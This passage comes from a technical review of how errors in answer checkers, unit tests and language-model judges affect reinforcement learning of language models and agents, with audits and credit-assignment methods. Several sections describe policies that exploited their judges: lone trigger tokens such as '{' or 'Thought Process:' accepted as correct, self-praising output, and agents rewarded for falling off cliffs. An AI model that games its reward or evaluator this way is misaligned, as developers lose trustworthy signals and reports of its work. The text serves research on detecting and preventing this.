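Planted error rates are also only as accurate as the checker the researchers started from, as the rechecked answer keys show. Training may seem more tolerant of errors than it is, partly because the improvement was easy. Before any training, Egashira and colleagues' Qwen3 model solved 20.6% of problems with the sampling settings used in training, but 53.3% when it sampled less randomly. A model can make much of that gain by becoming more consistent, which may take far less information than learning to calculate. Plesner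 and colleagues could not separate better programming from better formatting, because they still penalized missing code blocks correctly when they flipped the test results.

The range of models is narrow too. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Since a Llama model collapsed at an error rate that a Qwen model tolerated, a rate that is safe for one model family may not be safe for another.

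## Audits of real evaluators and of runs that exploited them

When answer checkers make errors, they mostly reject right answers, while unit tests and language-model judges mostly accept wrong ones. Auditors measure these errors by having people or stronger models mark the same responses again. The resulting percentages are easy to misread because some are shares of all responses, some are shares of the responses that the evaluator accepted or rejected, and only some are error rates in the sense used so far.

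### Answer checkers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using GPT-4o's marks as the standard. The table gives each checker's recall, the share of right answers it accepts (one minus its false-negative rate). The first four columns show results on sets of mathematics problems.

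| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

At least 98% of the answers the evaluators accepted were right. Many rejections came from harmless differences in form, such as 45° where the stored answer was π/4. The evaluators accepted a smaller share of the correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more difficult to compare.

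*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 mathematics responses that another checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected. They came from a set of about a million, in which a model had answered each of about 250,000 problems four times. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of the rejected responses (38.5%) were correct, and a hand check of 200 of those found one mistake. The paper's abstract wrongly presents the 38% as a share of all responses. If nearly all the responses Prime Verifier accepted were correct, its false-negative rate was about 10%, in line with the recall figures above.

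When Xu and colleagues trained policies on hard problems, the checker found no correct response in about half of the groups early in training, while the language models found none in only 35%. In about 15% of groups, then, the checker's errors gave all eight responses the same score. Most of these groups should have produced an update.

An audit doesn't always need a second marker. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes testing a checker on rewritten versions of a stored answer. The checker should accept rewrites that keep the answer's meaning and reject those that change it. Gupta and Joshi report that four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites, and that two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of the equivalent rewrites. One checker accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, because it tolerates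 a fixed percentage of error.

### Unit tests

MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extended version has about 105. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that 15.3% of a small model's programs that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. But among programs that earned a reward during training and failed the additional tests, only 47.6% were wrong. The others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, different conventions or time limits.

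Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which asks for repairs to real software. An automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks. This is the share of tasks with a gap in their tests, and an ordinary policy may rarely find those gaps. Replacement tests can make the opposite error and reject correct repairs. Of the replacement tests written by language models, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution.

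Training on MBPP's leaky tests did little measurable harm. The study used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems, five times with the original tests and five times with the additional ones. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On new problems, the models trained with the additional tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74.

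The policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the gaps. The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. As with the wrong answer keys, there was probably no single trick that worked on every problem. Two other small models gave similar results, and the errors did not increase in longer runs of 800 steps. A larger model might still find a trick that works across problems.

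### Judges, reward models and human raters

Cai and colleagues report that, on 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while a language-model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. If half the answers were right, the judge's false-negative rate was 32% and its false-positive rate 67%, so J was almost zero. J would be at most 0.04 for any split between right and wrong answers, so the judge's verdicts would have been nearly useless for training.

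Other judges are far more accurate. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured six judges on a policy's own answers and found balanced accuracies between 0.93 and 0.99, equivalent to a J of 0.86 to 0.98. But a judge that marks ordinary answers well may still accept text with no answer in it. One judge in the study, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model, accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 84.7% of 471 problems, although it rejected nearly all of the other 13 trigger texts. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model accepted each of the 14 texts on at most 1.5% of problems.

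Tests of the same judge can give very different results. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-72B accepted single symbols and stock openings 66.8% of the time on average, but Huang and colleagues found an average of 1.2%. The tests used different trigger texts, and the instructions given to the judge may also have affected the results.

Learned reward models can err in the other direction, by rejecting correct responses. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, that found a false-positive rate of 2.0% and a false-negative rate of 39.2%. Both rates depend on the score the auditor sets as a pass. The wrong responses in this audit were artificially corrupted, which may make them easier to detect than a policy's own mistakes.

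People are reliable at deciding whether two mathematical answers match. Two annotators marked 1,000 examples for Huang and colleagues, and their agreement with GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judging programs is harder. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, closer inspection overturned 6 of 20 verdicts that a program was wrong. Reference material also contains errors. Gupta and Joshi report wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks. All these tasks have a correct result to check against, so the figures are weak evidence of how consistently people choose between two open-ended responses.

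### Policies that exploited their judges

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed even though the judge was about ten times the size of the policy. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on 30,000 questions, and the judge was a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer.

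Chance partly determines whether a policy finds such a weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs on MATH from *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026), in which the judge gave only a yes-or-no verdict. The runs used different random seeds, and five collapsed, mostly to empty outputs that became fixed within about 170 steps. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe. If half of all runs collapse, three runs will all succeed one time in eight.

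Huang and colleagues used a judge model only on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which raised its average recall on such answers from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. After about 450 training steps, the policy's reward surged, but the scores GPT-4o gave it later fell steeply. Most of the outputs that exploited the judge were a single symbol such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The rule-based checker couldn't prevent this, because rejecting these outputs sent them to the judge. On general science, the policy's best score was 35.9, below the 36.4 it had before training.

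Some exploits look more like ordinary answers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a policy raised its judge's score by praising its own output, with phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The developers made part of the reward depend on a rule-based check, which praise can't influence.

A stronger judge doesn't always detect exploitation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), scores from a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, revealed severe exploitation by policies trained with judges that don't reason before deciding. Its scores kept rising for policies trained with reasoning judges, but Gupta and Joshi report that the responses of these policies got undeserved high scores from the stronger judge too.

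### Why a static audit can mislead

A static audit tests an evaluator on a fixed set of responses, so it can't show how often a policy will write the texts that trigger errors. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculate a text's exposure by multiplying the number of responses per training step, the share of them that contain the text, and the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per step, a text that the policy writes 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times per step. A text that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times, so the policy should exploit the second text first, even though the judge accepts it less often.

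They tested this in 36 GRPO runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges. The policy exploited its judge in 12 of them. The text it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's answers than the original model, but on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three.

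All the exploitation happened on hard problems. Vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to these problems at the start, so a rewarded response got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8.

The judges' weaknesses in these experiments were natural, but the researchers first fine-tuned the policy to write trigger text more often, because only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses contained any. None of the three control runs without this fine-tuning led to exploitation. The experiments are good evidence about which weakness a policy will exploit first, but they don't show how often exploitation begins naturally.

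Averages also hide high error rates on hard prompts. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, judges working without a stored answer rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. If 90% of the correct responses in an audit came from the easiest quarter and the rest from the hardest, the audit would report a false-negative rate of 5.4%. In the same study, the judges' false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the responses got stronger. These measurements come from outside reinforcement learning, so error rates may change differently during training.

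A checker's errors on responses to the same prompt tend to occur together. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between failures on eight such responses, though differences in prompt difficulty may explain part of it. With that correlation, checking all eight gives about as much information as checking 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent responses. Different judges also share errors, and a panel of nine frontier models gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

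Training can increase an evaluator's errors even without an obvious trigger. In a study of medical answers, a weak judge marked responses against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the responses didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

### What better evaluators gained

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that re-marks the responses a rule-based checker rejects. Using it in training raised the average accuracy of two policies by 2.6 and 2.8 points and made training steps 6% longer. But Xu and colleagues trained on 5,000 problems they chose because the original checker made errors on them, and most of the improvement came from a new benchmark of problems whose answers are hard to check. On the other three benchmarks, the average gains were 0.2 and 1.6 points.

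Huang and colleagues combined a rule-based checker with a general-purpose 1.5-billion-parameter model that had no special training as a judge. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3, and training took 25.7% longer. When they used their fine-tuned judge instead, the best average before the collapse was 55.6.

They had more success with xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks throughout training. But a judge that resists exploitation may still improve the policy only slightly. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify classified answers far more accurately than a rule-based checker, yet improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In another study they cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate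 improved it.

Another approach is to train a judge on the texts that trigger its errors. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, this cut the average number of false positives during a run from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. The original average was far above the median, which suggests that a few collapsed runs produced most of the original errors. Eight runs on two datasets had collapsed with the original judges, and none of these collapsed with the retrained ones. But another search found new trigger texts that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so developers may have to repeat the search and retraining.

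When unit tests determine the reward, an audit before training can identify the problems whose tests need repair. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and ran both the reward tests and additional tests on them. During training, 45.9% of rewarded programs on the problems flagged by this audit failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of these false positives.

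### Auditing the policy's own responses

An audit should use responses that the current policy writes to its own training prompts. If a person checks 200 random responses and finds 10 evaluator mistakes, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a standard error of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. The exact 95% interval runs from 2.4% to 9.0%. This figure mixes false positives with false negatives, so it is better to sample accepted and rejected responses separately. Suppose an evaluator accepts 3,000 of 10,000 responses, and someone who can't see its verdicts checks 100 of each kind:

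| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Mistakes found in 100 checks | 10 | 5 |
| 95% interval for the share of mistakes | 4.9% to 17.6% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| Estimated mistakes among all responses | 300 | 350 |

An estimated 2,700 + 350, or 3,050, responses are correct and 6,950 are wrong. The false-positive rate is then 300/6,950, or 4.3%, and the false-negative rate is 350/3,050, or 11.5%, so J is 0.84. If only the share of mistakes among accepted responses varies over its interval, the false-positive rate ranges from 2% to 7%. If only the share among rejected responses varies over its interval, the false-negative rate ranges from 4% to 23%.

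Two hundred checks can therefore expose a serious problem without ruling out a small one. If an evaluator correctly rejects all of 200 wrong responses, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, wrong responses would earn more rewards than right ones on a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time. When successes are this rare, checking 200 accepted responses is more informative. In the earlier example with 1% true success and 2% false positives, about 133 of the 200 would be wrong, and the estimated share of wrong responses would have a standard error of 3.3 percentage points.

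Each response should come from a different prompt. If the 200 responses come from 25 prompts, with eight responses each, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.53, they provide only as much information as about 42 independent checks. The standard error in the first example then grows from 1.5 to 3.3 points.

Hand checks can also miss rare triggers. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy never exploited a text that initially earned fewer than 1.92 rewards per 256 responses (0.75%). If the judge always accepts the text, a text at that threshold appears in 0.75% of responses, and a sample of 200 has a 22% chance of containing no examples. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses from the policy, enough to expect about 30 examples at that rate, and sorted them with simple text-matching rules. Such rules find only known kinds of trigger, so people still need to read accepted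 responses that look unusual.

The audit also has to continue during training. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark responses to 1,000 training questions, and they detected the exploitation from the gap between its marks and the training reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend publishing both error rates, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Since a policy's responses can also fool a stronger judge, people should check some of the responses that both judges accept.

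## Experiments with agents that act over many steps

Most of the evidence so far comes from policies that write one long answer. An agent works in turns, and in each turn it reads an observation, writes some reasoning and an action, such as a search query or a command to a robot arm, and sees the result. The evaluator usually scores only the finished episode, so credit diffuses over every turn. According to Zhang, typical episodes run from 10 to more than 100 turns and from 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. In one setup for repairing software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

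An agent's success also depends on luck. A tool can fail or a website can time out, so the same actions may succeed in one episode and fail in the next. Experimenters often can't go back to an earlier turn, because they would have to restore the environment as well as the text. Many simulators can restore an earlier state, but live websites and physical robots can't.

### One wrong call in 64 turns

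Zhang illustrates the problem with a hypothetical agent that has to cancel a customer's order. Four of the eight episodes in its group succeed. In one of the failed episodes, the agent makes a wrong tool call at turn 3, opening the record of another customer with the same name. It then works carefully on the wrong order, checking whether it has shipped, retrying a call that timed out and writing a clear confirmation.

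| Turns | Chance of success before → after | Exact advantage | What a uniform rule assigns to each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2: looking up the name | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 3: opening the wrong record | 0.50 → 0.05 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| 4–64: careful work on the wrong order | 0.05 → 0 | −0.05 in total | −0.50 |

Dividing by σ, which is 0.5 here, doubles the values in the last column to −1. If all turns are equally long, 98% of the penalty falls on turns other than the wrong one. Successful episodes reward the same careful habits, so the unfair penalties average out, but only over many episodes.

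GRPO's baseline is also too high for these later turns. After turn 3 the expected score is at most 0.05, but GRPO still subtracts the group average of 0.5. In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show that a poor baseline adds variance in proportion to the square of its distance from the best baseline, which is roughly the expected score at that point. If the expected score is 0.05, the squared distance is roughly 0.2025 for GRPO's baseline and 0.0025 for no baseline. In a search task, they found that this mismatch could become much larger as they allowed more turns. GRPO became unstable in longer interactions, while PPO, which uses a value network, stayed stable but learned slowly.

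### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Eight episodes that start from the same state often pass through the same web page or room again. GiGPO, the method that Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) propose in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, uses these coincidences instead of generating new continuations:

1. Run a group of episodes and calculate each episode's advantage, as in GRPO.
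2. Find every state that occurs more than once, whether in different episodes or within one.
3. For each action taken from that state, add up the rewards that follow, counting later rewards slightly less.
4. Subtract the average for that state to get a step advantage, with or without dividing by the standard deviation.
5. Add the step advantage to the episode's advantage.

In their example, an agent on a page of search results clicks the second item, which is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and completes the task. In another episode, the agent clicks "next page" from the same results and fails. Suppose each turn of delay reduces a reward by 5%, and the successful purchase comes one turn after the click on the first item:

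| Action on the results page | Turns until the reward | Discounted reward | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 1 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Second item | 3 | 0.86 | +0.26 |
| Next page | never | 0 | −0.60 |

The advantages rank the right click above the wrong one, as they should, but only because the wrong click causes a delay. The wrong click still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it.

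Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They used the same settings for every method and three random seeds. These are the success rates without division by the standard deviation in GiGPO:

| Task and model size | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 72.8 ± 3.6 | 86.1 ± 4.7 |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6 ± 5.2 | 90.2 ± 2.3 |
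| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 56.8 ± 3.8 | 67.4 ± 4.5 |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1 ± 3.7 | 75.2 ± 3.8 |

This comparison is some of the best evidence for finer credit assignment, because both methods generated the same number of episodes and used the same final scores. The extra calculation took 0.54 seconds of an iteration lasting about 363 seconds, or roughly 0.15%, although Feng and colleagues report less than 0.002%.

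GiGPO depends on states that recur. Throughout training, more than 65% of states in ALFWorld recurred, partly because untrained agents went in circles. If no state recurs, the step advantages are zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. Two states can also look the same when the agents' histories differ. For example, two agents may see the same room when only one has finished half the task.

### Pooling similar actions in hindsight

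Hindsight methods use the outcomes of completed episodes to identify which actions were common in successful ones. If an agent makes a certain choice in 40 episodes and 30 of them succeed, the estimated chance of success after that choice is 75%. But agents write free text, so almost every search query is unique. An action that occurs only once gets an estimate of 1 or 0, the same as the episode's final score.

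Jiang and colleagues' method, HPO, pools actions with similar meanings. An encoder turns each state and action into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together. HPO then looks for a scoring function that gives turns from successful episodes a higher average score than turns in general. Two turns' scores can differ by at most the distance between their embeddings, so differently worded versions of the same question get nearly the same score. HPO combines these step scores with the episode's advantage.

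They report steadier training on several long tasks. Pooling could still hide important mistakes. For example, opening the right customer's record and opening the record of another customer with the same name may have almost identical embeddings.

### Choosing how much local credit to use

GiGPO adds episode and step advantages in the same proportion at every turn. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which gives the step advantage more weight when the policy's response was more surprising:

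surprise ratio = average negative log-probability per token in this turn / the episode's average over turns

weight = 0.5 + 0.25 × surprise ratio, up to a maximum of 1

advantage = (1 − weight) × episode advantage + weight × step advantage

Suppose a sound action in a failed episode has an episode advantage of −1 and a step advantage of +0.8. If its surprise ratio is 0.4, the step advantage gets a weight of 0.6 and the combined advantage is +0.08. If the ratio is 2, the weight is 1 and the combined advantage is +0.8. GACA can therefore reinforce a good action in a failed episode, which HAPO and CSCR can't do because they never change the sign of the episode advantage.

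The reason for this rule is that an uncertain policy may be choosing between actions with very different consequences, which an episode score can't separate. But the uncertainty measure covers all the text of a turn, so unusual wording also raises it.

The most useful test kept the training procedure the same and changed only the weights, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld:

| Weight on the step advantage | Success rate |
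|---|---|
| 0 (episode advantage only) | 85.94% |
| 1 (step advantage only) | 84.60% |
| 0.5 at every turn | 93.05% |
| 0.75 at every turn | 92.41% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled within each episode | 88.54% |
| GACA's weights | 96.88% |

Combining the two kinds of credit gained about 7 points over the episode advantage alone, and adapting the weights added nearly 4 more. The second gain is less certain because the main result comes from the best of many checkpoints of a single trained model. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, the standard deviation of success on ALFWorld across seeds was up to 5 points.

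The episode-only result is 13 points above the 72.8% that Feng and colleagues got with GRPO, although neither run compared individual steps. Longer training and the choice of checkpoint may explain much of that difference. Comparing GACA's 96.88% with the published 72.8% would therefore overstate the benefit of finer credit.

### Dividing an episode's advantage with a rubric

GiGPO and GACA need a reliable final score and repeated states, but *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses neither. A judge model, GPT-5.4, writes a rubric for each task after seeing the group's episodes. It then marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable, and cites the steps responsible. The episode's score is passes minus failures, divided by passes plus failures. GRPO turns these scores into advantages as usual.

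DRACO then divides each episode's advantage among its steps. A step's quality is the fraction of the criteria citing it that passed, and a step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. Each step's share of the advantage is proportional to its quality if the advantage is positive, and to one minus its quality if the advantage is negative.

One of their examples is a real seven-step episode with two passed criteria and three failed ones. Its score is (2 − 3)/5, or −0.2, but its advantage is positive because the rest of the group did worse. With an illustrative advantage of 1 and illustrative token counts, the result is:

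| Step | Criteria passed / failed | Quality | Share of the total | Tokens | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 | 1.00 | 23% | 40 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 1 / 0 | 1.00 | 23% | 40 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 1 / 1 | 0.50 | 12% | 30 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1 / 2 | 0.33 | 8% | 50 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 2 / 2 | 0.50 | 12% | 30 | 1.21 |
| 6 | 1 / 2 | 0.33 | 8% | 60 | 0.40 |
| 7 | none | 0.61 | 14% | 60 | 0.74 |

GRPO would give every token an advantage of 1, for a total of 310. DRACO keeps that total but gives steps 1 and 2 three times as much as steps 4 and 6. The evidence for this split is thin, because the perfect quality of steps 1 and 2 comes from one broad criterion that cites six of the seven steps. Steps 4 and 6 failed more criteria than they passed, but training still reinforces them because DRACO never changes the sign of an advantage.

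The same rule can concentrate blame on one turn. In the 64-turn episode, suppose the judge cites turn 3 for a failed criterion, cites ten other turns only for passed criteria, and doesn't mention the remaining 53. If all turns are the same length, turn 3 gets 11 times its former penalty, the ten approved turns get none, and the other 53 get the same penalty as before. If the judge cites the wrong turn, that turn gets the elevenfold penalty instead.

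DRACO also divides a step's share of the credit among its tokens, so a longer faulty step gets a weaker update per token. This could bring back, within steps, the length bias that Dr. GRPO removed.

Gandhi and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. They tested it on new AppWorld tasks, a harder set with unfamiliar apps, and customer-service tasks in banking:

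| Training | AppWorld | AppWorld, harder | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| GRPO with AppWorld's own tests | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric, uniform credit | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Fixed rubric, step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| New rubrics, uniform credit | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| New rubrics, step credit (DRACO) | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |

On the first set, DRACO scored 5.3 points higher than GRPO with exact tests, but only 3.2 points higher than training with the same rubrics and uniform credit. The other 2.1 points of its lead over GRPO may come from GPT-5.4's knowledge or from graded scores that reward partial success. Even random rewards raised the model to 74.0%. The repeated evaluations used the same trained checkpoints, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

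Step credit did little with the fixed rubric because the policy soon passed nearly all of the rubric's criteria. Verdicts can't distinguish the steps of an episode when they are all the same, which happened in 76% of episodes with the fixed rubric and 48% with the new ones. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the judge attributed failures to the right steps.

Using the policy as its own judge cut the judging cost from $1,607 to $316, and success on the first set was 81.1%, still slightly above GRPO with exact tests. In a separate check of single judgements, the policy passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, but failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 had passed. Measured against GPT-5.4, nearly all its mistakes were therefore too lenient.

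### Giving a group the same luck

If one agent meets a broken tool and another doesn't, the difference in their scores partly reflects luck. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) tests a simple remedy, giving all the episodes in a group the same random faults. When two agents each make the same request for the nth time, the tool either works for both or fails for both. The agents still make their choices independently.

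The variance of the difference between two scores is normally twice the variance of a single score. Pairing removes the part due to luck. In Sakib's simulated office, luck accounted for 33% to 38% of the variance in scores before training and 44% to 53% after it. But a more reliable comparison of scores doesn't always make the gradient less noisy.

Pairing clearly helps when all eight episodes in a group are correct and the evaluator rejects 10% of correct episodes at random. With pairing, the evaluator rejects either all eight or none, so their scores stay equal, as they did when Plesner and colleagues flipped the scores of whole groups.

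Pairing hurts in another of Sakib's examples, where the policy chooses once between a right and a wrong action with equal probability. The correct gradient is nearly the same in every group, about 0.22. With pairing, one group in ten loses its whole gradient, whereas most groups lose little or nothing when mistakes are independent. Pairing reduces the variance of score differences by 9%, from 0.495 to 0.450, but makes the gradient's variance 2.2 times as large.

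For this kind of one-sided mistake and advantages without division by σ, Sakib derives an exact condition. Pairing lowers the gradient's variance when

average of |g|² < average of (sum over correct episodes of |Sᵢ − S̄|²) / G²

where g is the group's gradient without evaluator mistakes, Sᵢ is the gradient of episode i's log-probability, S̄ is the group's average of these, and G is the number of episodes. So pairing helps when successful episodes differ a lot from the group's average in ways that mostly cancel out. It hurts when they all push the policy in the same direction.

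Sakib trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with and without pairing, using three seeds for each kind of noise. The gradient's variance was lower with pairing at all eight checkpoints tested, by 40% to 63% for tool faults and 21% to 30% for evaluator mistakes. The effect on learning was much less clear:

- With tool faults, final success was 66.8% with pairing and 61.8% without. The gains for the three seeds were 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points.
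- Sakib had registered a stricter test in advance, based on average success throughout training. Tool-fault training missed it because one seed showed no gain.
- With evaluator mistakes, the average over training differed by only 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.9 to +3.3.

Pairing has a drawback that may explain part of this. When all eight agents meet the same fatal fault, they all fail, so their scores are identical and the group produces no update. With tool faults, scores were identical within 52% to 54% of paired groups, compared with about 13% of independent groups. Wang and colleagues' filter for low-variance prompts would discard such groups, but it couldn't recover the missing signal.

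One of the runs whose checkpoints showed much lower gradient variance did not learn faster. Lower gradient variance is therefore weak evidence of faster learning, at least over 100 updates.

### Scoring instructed agents from images

Developers of robots and game-playing agents often have no program that can check whether the agent followed an instruction such as "pick up the key". They can instead use a vision-language model, which processes images or video together with text. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied models that turn the agent's recent behaviour and the instruction into embeddings. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is highest when they point in the same direction. These rewards arrive during the episode, so they could in principle reduce credit diffusion.

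An agent's behaviour can be similar to an instruction without fulfilling it. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words but require different actions. For "pick up a tool, then fix a machine", an agent can get a high score just for picking up the tool. For "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance", it may score well after doing both in the wrong order. Huang and colleagues reversed recordings, negated instructions, swapped the order of two tasks and removed one of them. The models still gave high scores to behaviour that no longer matched the instruction.

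They then trained agents in three games: Montezuma's Revenge, the navigation game Minigrid and the survival game Crafter. Pixl2R scores the current image, while ELLM- scores changes over the agent's recent behaviour. DEIR doesn't use instructions and rewards the agent for seeing something new. BiMI is the correction that Huang and colleagues propose. Higher scores are better:

| Extra reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
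|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- with BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Without the correction, agents trained with either vision-language reward did worse in every game than agents given no extra reward, though only slightly worse in Montezuma. In Montezuma, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

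Huang and colleagues compared false rewards with missed ones by planting errors in an exact reward. In one version, they removed the reward from some percentage of subgoals. In the other, they added a one-time reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of locations on the map. False rewards did more harm, but a map has many more locations than subgoals, so the same percentage produced many more false rewards than missed ones. The result supports caution about false rewards but doesn't measure how much worse they are.

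BiMI changes the reward in two ways. First, it gives a fixed reward once per instruction, and only if the similarity passes a high threshold. Second, it subtracts the share of recent steps on which the model marked that instruction as fulfilled. An instruction marked as fulfilled on 30% of those steps earns 0.7 instead of 1, so instructions that are marked too often earn less.

The threshold comes from examples of correct behaviour and ensures that most of them still pass. This limits missed rewards but doesn't guarantee a low rate of false rewards. That rate depends on how highly the model scores wrong behaviour.

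BiMI greatly improved both models in Minigrid and worked well with DEIR in Montezuma. In Crafter, adding only the correction lowered both scores, and every version with a vision-language reward did worse than using no extra reward. A stricter evaluator is therefore not enough when its judgements fit the task badly.

### A stricter threshold for robot episodes

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, use a vision-language model to classify whether the robot completed the instruction, based on a video of the whole episode. They fine-tune the model on real episodes with success labels, and count an episode as a success only if the probability of "yes" is above a set threshold. They report that this substantially reduces false positives.

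The policy is then trained to imitate only the accepted episodes. Credit still diffuses, because every action in an accepted episode, including mistakes, gets a weight of 1. A false negative only wastes an episode, but a false positive trains the policy to imitate an entire failed episode.

A strict threshold makes sense when episodes are cheap. Suppose 100 of 500 episodes succeed:

| Threshold | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share of accepted episodes that failed |
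|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90 | 80 | 47% |
| Strict | 60 | 12 | 17% |

The strict threshold loses a third of the successes that the loose one would keep, but the remaining data are much cleaner.

Guo and colleagues could make episodes cheaply because they generated most of them with a world model, a video model that predicts what the cameras will see after each action. This adds another source of error, since the evaluator may correctly recognise success in a video of something that couldn't happen. They tested the world model on 50 short clips of a robot handling objects, of which 30 showed successes and 20 showed failures:

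| World model's training data | Successes predicted as failures | Failures predicted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 2 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
| Demonstrations and the policy's own episodes | 4 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

When trained mainly on successes, the world model predicted success for more than half of the attempts that failed. Adding the policy's own failures to the training data nearly eliminated these false successes, but the model also predicted failure for two more attempts that succeeded. The test included only 20 failures, so the true rate of false successes after the change could still be well above 5%.

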